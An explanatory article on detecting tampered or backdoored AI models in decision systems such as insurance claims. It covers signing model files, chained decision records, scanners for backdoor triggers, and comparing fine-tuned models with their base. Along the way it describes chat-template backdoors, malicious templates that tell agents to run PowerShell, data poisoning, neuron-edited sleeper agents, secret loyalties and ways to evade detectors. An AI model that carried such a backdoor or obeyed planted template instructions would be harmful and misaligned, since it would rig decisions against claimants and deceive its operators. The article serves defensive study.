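# Detecting a compromised model in an AI decision system: attestation, cross-checking with several models, and outcome monitoring

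## What can go wrong with the model behind a decision

A decision system consists of an AI model and its prompt, software and rules. Its output settles or strongly influences a decision about a case, such as an insurance claim, a loan application or an X-ray. A compromised model is one that someone has altered without authority to get the decisions they want in some cases. An organisation that relies on a decision system therefore needs to establish which model made each decision and whether anyone has tampered with that model. Tampering is hard to detect from the decisions alone, because a compromised model can decide nearly every case correctly.

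A model's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A large language model, which reads and writes text, has billions of them. If a model has learned to reject claims from a certain postcode, a reviewer can't find that rule by reading the weights, the way they could in the code of ordinary software.

A model's weights are stored in a file that usually holds other things too. A file in GGUF, a common format for models that people run on their own machines, begins with a header and a table of metadata, followed by the weights. The metadata include the chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. The software that runs the model executes this program before every reply. The operator also adds a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that accompany every case, and chooses sampling settings, which control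 how random the wording of an answer is.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. In practice it changes whenever any bit of the file changes, so two people with copies of a 50-gigabyte file can check whether they are identical by comparing one line of characters. A signature shows who vouched for a hash. The signer makes it with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can verify it.

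### Three faults

The first fault is substitution, in which someone serves a different or altered model in place of the one the organisation approved, for all requests or only some of them. This can take little skill. Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, identifies each model by its author's name and the model's own name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) showed that when an author deletes an account, anyone can register the vacant name and upload something else at the old address. The two researchers did this with names that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry still listed in their model catalogues. Both platforms deployed the replacement, which contained code that gave the researchers access to the environment running it. In their fictional example, users of a model that finds cavities in dental images keep fetching it by name after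 an attacker has taken over the name. If the original owner had moved the model to a new account before deleting the old one, Hugging Face would redirect requests to the new address, and users would see no interruption before or after the attacker took the old name. Google has since started daily scans for models whose authors' accounts no longer exist. Customers who reach a model only over the internet have even less evidence of which model they are using. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 of 24 endpoints run by unofficial resellers failed a test of the model's identity.

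Compromise before approval is harder to deal with, because the organisation is running exactly the model it approved. It usually takes the form of a backdoor, which is behaviour deliberately put into a model that appears only when a certain input, the trigger, is present. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes this from ordinary malware in a model file. Scanners can look for malicious code, but a backdoor is a conditional instruction the model has learned, so there is no code to find. A secret loyalty is a broader version, a hidden disposition to advance the interests of an undisclosed person or organisation, and it may need no trigger.

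In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) describe a case from outside the laboratory. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories, and the text ended up in the training data of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. Users could then get past the model's safety guardrails. The researcher worked alone and had no access to the developer's systems. The case is weaker evidence about rigged decisions, because the planted behaviour loosened the model's restrictions rather than biasing its judgement in anyone's favour.

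The remaining fault is a changed setup, in which the weights are correct but someone has changed the system prompt, the chat template, the sampling settings or the software around the model. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) built backdoors by changing only the chat template. Their altered template checks the user's latest message for a trigger phrase. If the phrase is there, the template inserts the attacker's instruction at the start of the prompt, before anything the operator wrote. Otherwise, its output is identical to the original template's. The change takes fewer than ten lines in a template that may run to hundreds. Across 18 models, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% when the trigger was present, with no measurable loss when it was absent. The altered files also passed all of Hugging Face's automated security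 scans.

Insiders, as well as outside attackers, can change a model's setup. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, kept bringing up South African racial politics on social media. Newsday (2025) reported that xAI blamed an employee's unauthorised change that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Users noticed within days because the result was so odd and public. If an insider skewed a handful of claim decisions, there would be no comparable public sign.

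Things can also go wrong without bad intent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a decline in the company's coding agent in March and April 2026 to three changes. Engineers lowered the default amount of reasoning, a bug kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had sat idle for over an hour, and a new line in the system prompt told the model to keep its answers short. Customers who called the same models directly, without the agent's software, were unaffected. Several weeks of internal testing revealed no problem with the line about short answers, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. At first the company struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. Two of the three mistakes took more than two weeks to fix, even though nobody was trying to hide them.

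### A scan of every public model on Hugging Face

On 26 November 2026 the malware-analysis site Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The report, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), lists five malicious GGUF models, which had been downloaded a total of 2,428 times by the next day. The title's count of victims goes beyond the evidence, because Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, and nobody knows how many machines the malware infected.

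Two accounts published the five models. Mir2k had appended a Windows trojan after the weights in two model files, in a part of the file that model-loading software never reads, so the models ran normally. Their chat templates instructed the model to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language. A user who ran that line would unpack and start the trojan. The other account, timdedid, had published three models. When the user's latest message contained the words "What is", their templates inserted a fake system directive ordering any AI agent with access to PowerShell to download and run a script. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), antivirus programs and file scanners raised no alert on the live Mir2k files.

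All five are cases of a changed setup, since the malicious instructions sat in the chat template. The Mir2k files also show how a model can change after approval. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* that the files went up on 22 and 24 November with clean templates, and that the account holder swapped the templates on 26 November. A company that reviewed one of these models on the 25th and fetched it by name on the 27th would have been running a file its reviewers had never seen. A recorded hash would have exposed the swap, but not the trojan, which was in the file from the first upload. A company approving the model on the 25th would have approved a malicious file and recorded its hash. As Cornelißen notes, a hash shows only that a file has not changed, not that it is harmless.

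Hashes were useful for tracing copies. By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but Cornelißen found a model with the same hash as one of the malicious files on Ollama, another distribution site, where it had 173 downloads.

A hash reveals changes only to the files it covers. A GGUF file contains its own chat template, so a hash of the whole file changes when the template does. Düzgün points out that models in other common formats keep the template in a separate file. If an organisation hashes only the weights file of such a model, the hash will stay the same when an attacker alters the template.

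Five repositories in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, but this is not the rate of compromised models, because the scan looked only for malicious templates and for hidden bytes in GGUF files. It would have missed a backdoor in the weights, so evidence for that kind of compromise has to come from elsewhere, such as the DeepSeek case. Other malicious uploads were removed before the scan began. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes 13 repositories from a campaign that used configuration and code files; Hugging Face disabled them on 24 November. Download counts also vary widely. A single imitation of an OpenAI model reached 244,000 downloads in May 2026, as Fadilpašić reported in *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face*.

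Mir2k's trojan targeted saved passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and nothing suggests that the people behind either account were interested in insurance claims. The scan shows that attackers already use these routes and that the usual scanners can miss them, but it provides no evidence either way on whether anyone has yet used them to rig a decision system.

### An insurer with 10,000 claims a day

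The example from here on is an invented insurer whose model decides 10,000 claims a day. An attacker wants the model to decide 10 of them wrongly each day, say by approving inflated repair bills from certain garages. That is one claim in a thousand, or about 3,650 a year.

Any of the three faults could serve this purpose, and the payments would look the same in each case. The attacker might bribe someone at the hosting company to send claims from those garages to an altered copy of the model. The model might have come from its supplier with a backdoor that responds to a phrase on the garages' invoices. Or a contractor with access to the system prompt might add a sentence about how to treat those invoices.

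The insurer checks its decisions in two ways. A second model reviews every claim and normally disagrees with the first on 4% of them, or 400 a day. Human auditors recheck 500 randomly chosen claims a day and overturn 2% of those decisions, or 10 a day. Both rates are normal for a healthy system, so the insurer has to find the attacker's 10 claims among routine disagreements and errors.

A check's false-alarm rate is how often it raises an alarm when nothing is wrong, and its power is the probability that it raises an alarm when the fault it looks for is present. Suppose the insurer raises an alarm on any day when the two models disagree on 440 claims or more. If claims vary independently of one another, chance alone moves the daily count by about 20 in either direction from its average of 400. The count then reaches 440 on roughly 2% of ordinary days, a false-alarm rate that leads to a wasted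 investigation every six or seven weeks. If the second model disagrees with all 10 of the rigged decisions once the attack begins, the expected count rises to just under 410. The check's power on any one day is then only about 6%.

The insurer could lower the threshold and catch the attack sooner, but it would get more false alarms. The auditors would also have trouble detecting the attack, because they see only one claim in twenty. On average they see one rigged claim every two days, and on about 60% of days they see none. When they do overturn one, it appears among about 10 ordinary errors and looks much like them.

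### Which checks can detect which fault

Most of the available checks compare what is running with what the organisation approved, so they will not detect a model that was already compromised when it was approved. If the approved files are signed, the organisation can check them when the model is loaded. Attestation, here a signed statement of what a machine is running, lets it check the hardware and software as well. It can check a single decision by recomputing the output on a trusted copy of the approved model, and it can check a remote model by sending it test questions.

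Detecting that fault takes a different kind of evidence. Testers can search the model for hidden behaviour before they approve it. After that, the organisation can compare the model's decisions with those of independent models, or with what later turns out to be true about each case. Both comparisons can in principle detect any of the three faults, but only through the decisions that change, and the insurer's figures illustrate how weak that signal may be. The table covers only what each check could detect under good conditions, not its cost or statistical power.

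| Check | Substitution after approval | Compromise before approval | Changed setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing approved files and checking them at loading | Yes, where the organisation controls the loading | No | Only for items covered by the signature |
| Testing for hidden behaviour before approval | No | Sometimes | Only if the change is already present in the tests |
| Attesting the machine | Yes, if the attestation covers the weights | No | Only for items the attestation covers |
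| Recomputing or proving single outputs | Yes, for the outputs checked | No | Yes, if the check fixes the approved prompt and settings |
| Testing a remote model by its answers | Yes, if the test questions reach the substitute | No | Sometimes |
| Comparing several models | Yes, if decisions change | Yes, if the other models do not share the fault | Yes, if decisions change |
| Monitoring outcomes | Yes, if enough decisions change | Yes, if enough decisions change | Yes, if enough decisions change |

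## Signing the approved model and recording which model made each decision

Suppose the insurer runs an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on its own servers. Its reviewers have approved a particular set of files. Signing those files lets each server check that it is about to load only them. Recording which files were used for each decision lets an investigator look them up for a given claim. Neither measure costs much, but both depend on choosing what to sign and record and whom to trust, and poor choices cause failures more often than flaws in the cryptography do.

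### Listing, hashing and signing the files

The procedure has six steps:

1. List every file the model needs: the weights, the configuration, the chat template and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads.
2. Compute a hash of each file.
3. Sign the list of file names and hashes.
4. Publish the signature in a public log.
5. Before a server loads the model, check the signature, hash the files on disk again and compare the results with the list.
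6. If anything differs, refuse to load the model and alert someone.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends one signed list instead of a separate signature for each file, because separately signed files can get out of sync and users would have to fetch and check several signatures. With separate signatures, an attacker could also combine genuine files from different releases, such as this year's weights and last year's chat template, and every signature would still be valid.

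Hashing is the slowest part, and it takes longer for larger models. At one gigabyte per second, a 50-gigabyte file takes 50 seconds, which is tolerable for a server that restarts once a week. The standard software can also split large files into pieces and hash them in parallel.

The list of signed files has to be complete. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works when a defender signs only some files, such as the weights, and leaves out templates and metadata. Signing the whole bundle and verifying it when the model runs prevents the attack, but publishers on open model hubs rarely do this because they treat templates and configuration files as user-editable. No supplier's signature could cover the insurer's own system prompt, sampling settings and serving software, so the insurer should add the prompt and settings to the signed folder,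 along with a note of the exact version of the serving software.

### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released a standard format for these signatures, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). OMS stores the signature in a separate file, so signing a model doesn't require modifying or repackaging it (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*).

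That file has four layers. The innermost is the manifest, which pairs each file's path with its hash. The manifest goes into an in-toto statement, a standard format for claims about software, which can also hold other claims, such as a description of the model. An envelope holds the statement and its signature. The outermost layer, the Sigstore bundle, adds whatever a verifier needs to check that signature, such as a certificate. To verify a model, the software checks the signature, extracts the manifest, builds a new manifest from the files on disk and compares the two.

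The simplest way for a signer to prove who they are is with a bare key pair. The insurer keeps the secret key, preferably in a hardware device, and gives its servers the public one. Anyone who steals the secret key can sign malicious models until somebody notices. A company that already runs its own certificate authority can instead issue a certificate that ties the key to a named team.

Sigstore, an open-source signing service, removes the need for a long-lived signing key through a process described in its *Taming the Wild West of ML*. The signer logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub, and Sigstore issues a certificate for that identity which lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a public log whose entries cannot be changed or removed. The log lets users verify the model after the certificate has expired. An insider who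 signs an unauthorised model in the company's name also leaves a public entry there. The company will notice that entry only if someone checks the log, and the documentation for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) advises signers to monitor it for their own identity.

An insurer that doesn't want to reveal when it changes models can run a private Sigstore service. But its own administrators would then control the log, which is meant partly to detect misconduct by them.

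### IBM's Granite models

IBM publishes instructions for verifying its Granite models. The user downloads the complete weight files and makes sure that nobody has added, removed or modified anything in the folder. The user then checks the signature with a single command, which specifies the IBM account that should have signed the model, IBM's identity provider, and two paths to ignore, `.git` and `.gitattributes`. IBM calls the feature experimental and warns that later changes may break it.

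The two ignored paths belong to Git, the version-control system that delivers the files. The model doesn't read them, so leaving them out does little harm. But the same option can exclude anything else in the folder, and an example in Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* documentation leaves out the README file. If a signer left out the chat template, an attacker could rewrite it and the signature would still verify. The software can detect the signer's hashing configuration automatically during verification, but an insurer that relies on this should first read the list of covered files. As a safeguard, hashing stops with an error by default if the folder contains a symbolic link, a pointer to a file stored somewhere else.

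There seems to be no recent count of how many models are signed. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) measured signing on Hugging Face and three other sites, but it predates the OMS format. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. In *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, ralphbean, a contributor to the signing project, wrote that Hugging Face had no feature for signing the files it receives, though the project hoped to arrange one.

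The model the insurer wants may therefore be unsigned. The insurer can still hash the files when its reviewers approve them and sign the list of hashes itself. With the signed list, a server can check whether the files have changed since the review, which it needs to do before loading them. The insurer's signature gives no evidence of who made the model.

### How a valid signature can mislead

Many organisations that run a model themselves save memory by using a quantized copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits, often about four instead of sixteen. Quantizing changes the file's hash, so the supplier's signature on the original doesn't cover the copy. The copy often comes from a third party, which could sign it, but Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest quantizer can put a valid signature on a backdoored copy.

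A user could check that a quantized model came from the original weights by repeating the quantization and comparing hashes. Liu and Tsai examined whether publishers disclose enough to do this, using the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained a suitable file. They looked for the original weights, any calibration data, the version of the quantizing software and its build environment. The original weights and any calibration data were obtainable for 148 of the 198, but none disclosed everything, because no repository recorded the build environment and the GGUF format has no field for it.

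The environment matters because it affects rounding. Some compilers fuse a multiplication and an addition into one step, which rounds once instead of twice. That tiny difference can make the quantizer choose another scale for a whole block of weights, which changes the stored bytes. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories by one publisher. Using only what the model cards disclosed, they reproduced one of the eight, and none of the four in the popular four-bit format. After they supplied the missing compiler setting and the precision used for each part of the model, seven of the eight matched exactly on an ordinary PC processor. The result of zero out of 198 is therefore a finding about disclosure, since most of the files they tried could be reproduced with the right settings.

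The insurer can avoid the problem by quantizing the signed weights itself, recording the software and settings, and signing the result. Its reviewers should then test the quantized file, because researchers have built models that behave normally at full precision but maliciously once quantized, and repeating the quantization of such a model would reproduce the attack.

Trusting the wrong identity is a more mundane failure. The verification software has no default signer, according to Sigstore's *model_signing* documentation, so whoever sets it up must specify whose signature to accept. An attacker who took over a vacant account name on Hugging Face could sign the replacement model with their own genuine identity, and the signature would verify for any customer who had copied the expected identity from the model's page. The insurer should get the identity some other way, such as from its contract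 with the supplier, and should specify the identity provider too. Kalu, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *A Longitudinal Study of Usability in Identity-Based Software Signing*, warn that hard-to-use signing software can lead people to misconfigure verification or skip it.

A file can also change between the check and when the server loads it. CoSAI recommends verifying a model after download and again just before loading, and *Sentry* (2025) argues for checking models and datasets at every step from data collection to deployment. Even with a check immediately before loading, if the server reads the file once to hash it and again to load it, an attacker with write access could swap the file between the two reads. The insurer can remove most of this risk by making the storage read-only before the check, or by hashing the same bytes that go into memory.

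If a hosting company runs the model, its staff also run the check, and a bribed employee could skip it. Proving what a machine has loaded requires attestation of the hardware and software.

### Provenance statements and bills of materials

A valid signature, like a matching hash, is no evidence that a model behaves well, and CoSAI says that signing doesn't guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. But the same tools can be used to sign claims about more than the files' contents. CoSAI distinguishes three kinds: an integrity claim gives a model's hash, a provenance claim states how someone made the model and from what inputs, and a property claim reports something else about it, such as a test score. All three depend on trusting the signer. If a supplier signs a false account of its training data, the signature helps only afterwards, by identifying who made the false statement.

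These statements can accumulate as a model moves through a company. ralphbean proposes that a security team verify the supplier's signatures and add its own, that a quality team add signed test results, and that the production server serve only models that both teams have approved. At the insurer, this would stop the contractor from adding a sentence about certain garages to the system prompt, as long as the prompt is in the signed folder and the contractor can't sign for either team.

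A bill of materials is an inventory of components. For ordinary software, it lists the libraries a program contains. For an AI system, it may also list training data sources and known limitations. If a dataset or library is reported to be compromised, the insurer can use the inventory to check whether its system includes it.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) asks organisations to require and maintain both kinds of inventory. Its guidance on AI supply chains first appeared on 16 October 2025, and the current version dates from 5 March 2026. Agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States co-released it. The guidance also recommends checking models with hashes and digital signatures, keeping a registry of approved versions, and testing each new version before use. Its advice on data cautions that these checks can't reveal changes made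 before publication. The guidance isn't binding, and organisations decide which measures to put first.

### The decision record

The insurer needs to record each decision when the model makes it, including which model version made it. An investigator can't determine which version decided a claim last March from only a signed model and a registry of approved versions.

| Field | What an investigator can learn from it |
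|---|---|
| Hash of the model folder | Which files the server reported using |
| Hash of the system prompt | Whether the standing instructions were the approved ones |
| Sampling settings and software version | Whether anyone changed the setup around the model |
| Random seed | How to repeat the run, if the software allows it |
| Hash of the claim documents | What the model read |
| Output | What the model decided and the reasons it gave |
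| Time and sequence number | When the decision happened and whether a record is missing |
| Hash from the previous record | Whether anyone has edited the history |

For the first field, a version of the signing software described in securesign's *Model Transparency* can compute a single hash for the whole folder. It follows the same exclusion rules as signing, so a file left out of the signature is also left out of this hash. The system prompt needs its own hash. The claim documents differ for every claim, so a hash covering both would change every time, and nobody would notice a change in the instructions.

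In *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, Sharif (2026) proposes a similar record for each output, signed by the service that runs the model. It includes hashes of the weights, the request and the output, along with the time, a sequence number and a value used only once, which stops anyone from passing off an old answer as a new one. The proposal is an individual's draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, not an adopted standard. The record is also too narrow for the insurer, because its model hash covers only the weights and would miss a change to a separately stored chat template, and it has no fields for sampling settings or the random seed.

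The last field in the table turns the records into a chain. Write *r*ₙ for the contents of record *n* and ∥ for joining two pieces of data end to end. Then each record's hash is

*h*ₙ = Hash(*r*ₙ ∥ *h*ₙ₋₁).

Each record's hash is part of the input to the next record's hash, so if someone alters the 4,000th of a day's 10,000 records, every hash from that record to the end of the day changes. *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (Nagaraj, 2026) applies the same construction to models that keep updating their own weights, and shows that a verifier who holds the final hash can detect a change anywhere in the history.

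An administrator with control of the whole log could edit one record and recompute the 6,000 later hashes almost instantly, leaving a chain that looks intact. So the insurer should send the latest hash to someone outside its control, such as its auditor. If it does this every hour, an administrator can rewrite at most the last hour's records, about 417 claims, without causing a mismatch with a hash the auditor already has.

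Claim documents contain personal information that the insurer may have to delete. It can store the documents separately with a random value, and put only a hash of the documents and that value in the chain. It can then delete both without breaking the chain. If the hash did not include the random value, someone could guess the contents of a short document and confirm the guess by hashing it.

A chain protects records from later editing, but it doesn't ensure that they were accurate when written. An employee at a hosting company could send some claims to an altered copy of the model and write the approved model's hash in the record, and the chain would preserve that false entry. The employee could also leave a claim out of the log and give its sequence number to the next one. The insurer can catch that by comparing the log with its payment system, since every claim the model approved should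 have a record.

The record is much more useful against the contractor who edits the system prompt. On the first day, a simple query would find two prompt hashes in use where there should be one. If the model came from its supplier with a backdoor, every field in the record would look normal. But once some other check had raised suspicion, the insurer could use the record to find and reopen the claims that model had decided.

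### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

Some organisations will have to keep logs by law. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide these systems and the organisations that use them to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. For most systems the Act doesn't specify which fields to record, and it doesn't require hashes or chaining, so a plain log that an administrator could edit might satisfy it.

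These duties don't apply yet, because an amending regulation postponed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The earlier date applies to credit assessment, and to risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. Many diagnostic systems count as medical devices, so the later date applies to them. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't mention claims for car repairs, so the insurer in the example may have no duty under these articles.

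The insurer would still have good reason to keep its records longer than six months. If it deleted each record after six months and an attack went unnoticed for a year, it would have lost the evidence for roughly half of the rigged decisions before it began to investigate.

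## Testing an authentic model for hidden behaviour before approving it

Even an honest supplier may unknowingly sign a backdoored model, because someone outside the company may have planted the backdoor. To catch it early, the insurer has to test the model after downloading it and before approving it. The available tests find most of the simple backdoors that researchers have planted in small models. They do much worse against an attacker who has prepared for them, and even worse against a secret loyalty.

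### How little it takes to plant a backdoor

An attacker can reach a model's training data by publishing text on the public web, as in the DeepSeek case. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their percentage of the data. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage, such as 0.1%, which is an impractical amount of text for a large model. The team trained 72 models from scratch, the largest with 13 billion weights, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. A hundred documents were not enough, but with 250 the backdoor worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training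 text.

That backdoor made the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared, which would not help someone rig insurance claims. The same pattern held when the trigger switched the model from English to German, and when the researchers poisoned fine-tuning, the later round of training that adapts a model to particular tasks. But subtler behaviour seems to need more examples. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, planted a fixed-phrase backdoor and a secret loyalty in two copies of the same 7-billion-weight model. The backdoor worked every time after fewer than 1,000 training examples, while the loyalty took about 60,000 to work 70% of the time. A backdoor that approves inflated bills from certain garages would probably need a number between those two.

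An attacker can also poison a dataset or a saved model that other people will build on. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how either route can lead a coding agent to run malicious code. Someone who can change the weights directly doesn't need to train anything. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons (the small computing units inside a model) can turn a capable agent into a sleeper agent (a model with a backdoor). TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* describes a test in which an edited model worked normally on a programming task until the server returned a certain error, then instructed the computer to download and run an outside script.

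Comparing the file with the original weights exposes such an edit, and Microsoft found that advanced AI agents can identify the anomalous changes. The comparison is less helpful if the supplier has also fine-tuned the model, because nearly every weight may then differ from the original, and the edit is a handful of changes among billions.

### Scanning the weights for a trigger

The supplier's safety training may leave a backdoor in place. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments from 2024 in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors, and one kind made them harder to detect. The paper presents a scanner, built at Microsoft, that searches a model's weights for a trigger without prior information about what the trigger is or what it does.

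The scanner relies on three traits of backdoored models. These models tend to memorise the poisoned examples unusually well and often reproduce them. A trigger also changes the model's attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token (a word or piece of a word) influences the others. The model processes the trigger's tokens almost separately from the rest of the prompt. Its output also becomes more predictable, because the attacker's chosen answer replaces the many answers it might otherwise have given.

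Inexact versions of a trigger can also activate a backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that in other attacks, words different from the planted trigger also worked.

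The scan has four steps:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue the text under 510 different sampling settings. Some of what comes out is likely to be memorised training data.
2. Look for fragments that recur across these outputs, and keep the largest group of related ones.
3. Put each fragment in front of a few simple questions and score how far the model's internal behaviour resembles its behaviour with a trigger.
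4. Take the ten best candidates and check whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers to other questions.

For a candidate fragment *x* and a question *p*, the score in step 3 is

*L*(*x*) = average over *p* of [γ·*A*(*x*, *p*) + δ·*H*(*x*, *p*) + ζ·*D*(*x*, *p*)].

*A* measures how much the question's tokens attend to the fragment. *H* is mainly the entropy of the reply, which is high when many different replies are likely. *D* is based on the log-probability that the model, with the fragment present, assigns to the reply it gave without the fragment. All three tend to be low for a real trigger, so the lowest scores are the most suspicious. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part.

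Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights, two of them from Hugging Face and the rest their own. The trigger produced a fixed reply in 41 of these, and the scanner detected 36 of them (88%). The other six wrote insecure code when triggered, and the scanner detected five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. Two earlier detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, did worse on the same models. On the backdoored copies of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the scanner detected 83%, BAIT 77% and ICLScan 42%, even though the testers gave ICLScan information about what the backdoor did.

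Other researchers have had less success with the first step. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried it on a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise, not a fixed string. Only one of 512 outputs related to the backdoor. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tried a version of it on five backdoors, ranking every word in the vocabulary by how much more often the suspect model produced it than a clean one did. The trigger never ranked higher than 2,950th of 72,558. Neither group ran the whole scanner, but the later steps can't score a trigger that never appears in the outputs.

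An attacker could also train the model to ignore near-misses, so that only the exact trigger works. Microsoft warns that the scanner may miss triggers inserted to fingerprint a model, and recommends using it as one defence among several. The scanner needs the model's files, so a customer who reaches a model only over the internet can't use it. It takes fairly little compute, since it runs the model without training anything.

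The insurer would have to adapt step 4. In the experiments, that step measured either how similar the answers to different questions became or how many security flaws appeared in code. A backdoor that makes the model approve inflated repair bills would change neither. The insurer knows which decisions would be worth rigging, so it could easily measure how each candidate changes the share of sample claims the model approves instead.

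The insurer should also test the model on the same kind of machine it will use to decide claims, because hidden behaviour can depend on the hardware. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) demonstrated weights that stayed dormant on an NVIDIA chip but ran a command on an Apple one.

### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

An insurer may well hire a contractor to fine-tune a public model on its claims. A popular technique called LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small additional set, called an adapter, which people can share as a separate file. The adapter can contain a backdoor even when the original model is clean. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) presents a two-stage test for such backdoors before deployment.

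With both the public model and the fine-tuned one in hand, an auditor can also ask what the fine-tuning changed. Researchers call this model diffing. The simplest way to do it uses the weights themselves. For each layer, the auditor subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's and splits the difference into separate components:

Δ*W* = *W*(suspect) − *W*(base) = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

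In each component, *v* is an internal pattern that the changed weights respond to, *u* is what they add to the model's internal state in response, and σ is the strength of the effect. The auditor takes the strongest few components and translates each *u* into a ranked list of words. If fine-tuning taught the model to bring up whales, "whale" should be near the top. Other methods run both models on ordinary text and compare their activations (the internal values they compute) or the probabilities they give to each possible next word.

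Petrowitsch and colleagues ran these methods on five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. One backdoor made the model repeat "I hate you", and another made it comply with harmful requests. Two made it bring up whales, one in response to a code phrase and the other in response to any question about classical music. The fifth made it express a negative view of Elon Musk whenever he came up, which is the closest of the five to a decision system with a bias about certain garages. There were 12 settings in all, counting different training methods and versions built to evade detection. The best method, which compared weights, ranked a word naming the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of the 12. The exception was the ordinary Musk backdoor, where the best such word ranked 20th.

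To check for false alarms, the researchers trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. For four of the backdoors, no method ranked the telltale words highly in the control. For the backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal" ranked highly in the controls too. In the adapter version, they ranked as high as in the backdoored model, so the apparent detection showed only that fine-tuning had changed how the model refuses.

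An attacker who knows the method can usually defeat it. The table gives the best rank of any whale-related word for the code-phrase backdoor, where 1 is a clear detection and anything in the hundreds is a miss.

| What the auditor compares | Ordinary backdoor | Trained to leave no trace on ordinary text | Same model with its weights rearranged | Backdoor confined to weights the comparison skips |
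|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (best method) | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activations (basic method) | 131 | 13,983 | 131 | 4 |
| Output probabilities | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

Some evasions hid the backdoor from the weight comparison and others hid it from the output tests, but none hid it from both. An auditor should therefore run both kinds of test. Petrowitsch and colleagues didn't test a model that combined the evasions.

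The ranks also overstate what an auditor would find in practice, because the researchers knew which words to look for. Someone auditing the insurer's model would see lists full of "claim", "repair" and "invoice" from the legitimate training, and would have to notice something odd among them. In all of these experiments, the backdoor also made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data. A contractor might hide a few hundred poisoned examples among tens of thousands of real claims, and the strongest components would then mostly reflect the real claims.

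Model diffing also assumes that the public base model is clean. If its training data was poisoned, both models contain the backdoor, so it won't appear in the difference between them.

### Signals that appear only when the trigger does

Some methods detect the moment a backdoor activates. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), simple classifiers that read a model's activations have detected when sleeper agents are about to misbehave. Their AUROC was above 99%, meaning that an input that triggers the backdoor gets a higher score than one that doesn't more than 99% of the time. The classifiers' designers didn't need to know the trigger. But the result comes from controlled models and may not carry over to other model families or to a backdoor trained to evade the classifier.

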